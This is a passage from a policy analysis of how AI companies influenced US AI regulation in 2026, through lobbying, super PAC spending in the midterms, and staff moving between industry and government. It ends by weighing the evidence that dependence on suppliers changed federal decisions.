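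A strict bill can help a supplier. James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat, said of AI companies that "you get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors" (Earle (2026), in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*). Suppose complying with a testing law costs $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $20 billion but 10% for one earning $200 million. The Great American AI Act would have spared smaller companies much of this burden, because it required only companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish risk plans.

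The three proposals are closer to what the companies' critics requested than to what the companies requested. On 16 September a coalition including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and several AI safety groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding government standards, compulsory independent audits and no weakening of strong state laws. ARI (2026), one of the signatories, published the letter. All three proposals would leave stronger state laws in place, and the SAFE AI Act would also set binding standards. The coalition's members do not sell frontier models to agencies, so they could not threaten to stop supplying them.

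But sponsors risk little by proposing a strict bill. The companies' influence may not be visible until committees rewrite the text, and Trump could veto a bill that passed.

The House's use of AI offers a small test of whether using a product makes politicians friendlier to its maker. Stan (2026) reported in *Congress spends 88% of its AI budget on ChatGPT* that Democrats, the loudest sceptics of AI, had also spent the most on it. They don't appear to have become friendlier, though a few staff subscriptions are far from dependence.

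### Lobbying

Lobbying could explain the companies' successes without any dependence. It also costs very little compared with what they spend on computers.

| Company or group | Period | Federal lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | First half of 2026 | $2.22 million, nearly double a year earlier |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | $3.53 million, nearly triple a year earlier |
| Google | First half of 2026 | About $6.5 million, similar to earlier years |
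| Microsoft | First half of 2026 | About $5 million, similar to earlier years |
| Meta | July to September 2026 | $5.9 million |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together | July to September 2026 | About $7.5 million |
| The same three together | January 2024 to September 2026 | About $37 million |

The figures for the first half of 2026 come from digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report. Meta spent more on lobbying than any other big technology company in the third quarter, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). The combined totals come from *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, published by the news division of POGO, a watchdog group. POGO found that the three companies spent about as much on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026 as in the previous two years combined.

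The published counts differ. POGO's percentages imply the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for $3.17 million of that, which would leave $2.9 million for Nvidia. But Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, reported that Anthropic alone outspent Nvidia. The counts may treat payments to outside lobbying firms differently. Either way, spending by the newer AI companies is rising fast.

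The older technology companies still have a larger presence in Washington. Eleven technology companies and their trade associations spent $20 million in the first three months of 2026, according to Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026). Meta was one of the biggest spenders but among the least important suppliers of chatbots to agencies, so money and access probably explain the success of Zuckerberg's call in May better than government dependence on the company does.

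OpenAI's $2.22 million in lobbying was slightly more than the Pentagon had committed to it under the $200 million agreement of 2025. Federal disclosures don't break spending down by subject, so some of that money may have gone toward winning contracts. Steinhauser exaggerated in telling POGO that all the money was "on the side of no regulation". Anthropic has spent heavily in favour of some regulation, and POGO itself noted that the companies disagree.

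### Campaign money and the November 2026 elections

Much more money went into elections than into lobbying. People close to OpenAI and Anthropic backed opposing super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. Leading the Future, which opposed strict regulation, got much of its money from an OpenAI executive and investors in the company. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, which favours more safeguards. That was more than OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together had spent on federal lobbying since the start of 2024.

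The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to an analysis by The Intercept that Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises. They spent $21.3 million of it on the race for a safe Democratic seat in New York, where one candidate, Alex Bores, had written a state law on AI safety. Groups linked to Anthropic mounted a $10 million effort for him, Earle reported, and Leading the Future attacked him. Bores lost in June but said the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue.

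Opponents of AI regulation did badly in the November 2026 midterms. Anger over data centres helped Democrats win control of Congress, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). Leading the Future lost its biggest general election bet, in South Carolina, and most Republicans backed by AI committees also lost. Public First called the result "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Voters were turning against AI anyway, so the result doesn't show that Public First's own spending worked.

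The most quoted figures combine AI with cryptocurrency, and the two industries spent $250 million between them. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that their side had lost nine of the twelve competitive races decided by the morning after the vote. They had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) adds that their committees also backed candidates who were certain to win anyway, all of whom won.

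Much of the money lost in competitive races probably came from the cryptocurrency industry. The Intercept found that only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) described committees changing tactics because of a backlash in both parties. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October and reported having $34 million left. Its total effort was larger than the direct figures suggest, because it had also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, a practice that a watchdog said broke disclosure rules.

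The result still affected the White House. Three days after the vote, the administration called off a technology panel with Zuckerberg and Huang, according to *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang* (Rowe, 2026). Both men's companies had signed the September accord. Officials had welcomed the two men then, but by November they apparently saw a risk in being seen with them.

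### People who move between companies and government

Personal connections gave some companies access that did not depend on a contract. Sacks stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in late March 2026 and, as a private citizen, helped stop the testing order two months later. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office and helped write the AI Action Plan, had been an executive at Scale AI. The company supplies training data to AI developers and sells to the Pentagon.

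People with government experience also work for the companies. Chris Lehane, who leads OpenAI's policy work, served in the Clinton White House. Alan Rozenshtein, who co-wrote the criticism of the late calls, is a former Justice Department lawyer, and his Lawfare biography lists him as working at Anthropic. Anthropic supported the order and had an interest in the dispute, but his account of the calls matches the news reports.

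These moves can spread useful knowledge, because a department that wants to test models needs people who have built them. They can also shape policy without anyone asking for a favour. Someone who has spent years at an AI company may sincerely believe that regulation would slow progress too much, and officials may trust that person more than an outsider. This effect is hard to separate from politics, since presidents choose advisers who already agree with them.

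The independence of the government's testers also matters. The Commerce Department's testing centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by PBS News. If the White House controls the testers, a company that wants a lenient result can appeal to a few political officials instead of a technical agency, and a company the White House dislikes would have reason to fear the arrangement.

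### Direct evidence that supply changed a decision

No document, testimony or official statement made public by early December 2026 appears to show the government softening a rule because it feared losing an AI supplier. The closest evidence is Emil Michael's admission that the Pentagon could not easily replace Claude, but the department still rejected Anthropic's terms.

If the anonymous accounts are right, the May 2026 reversal is direct evidence that executives can change a federal decision. But the reported reasons were dislike of regulation, pressure from friends of the administration and contempt for people worried about AI. No report mentioned a fear that Meta or xAI would withdraw a service.

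Officials would rarely write down a fear of losing a supplier, so its absence from the record doesn't prove that nobody felt it. Still, reporters learned who made the calls in May and which White House offices were receptive, and a threat to government services would have been a bigger story. Suppose someone thought there was a one in five chance that this fear had shaped the decision, and an even chance that reporters would have found out if it had. The lack of any such report should lower the first estimate to one in nine.

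Better evidence may come from Congress, where the new Democratic majorities will be able to subpoena companies and officials from January 2027. They could ask for the drafts, emails and call records behind the testing order.
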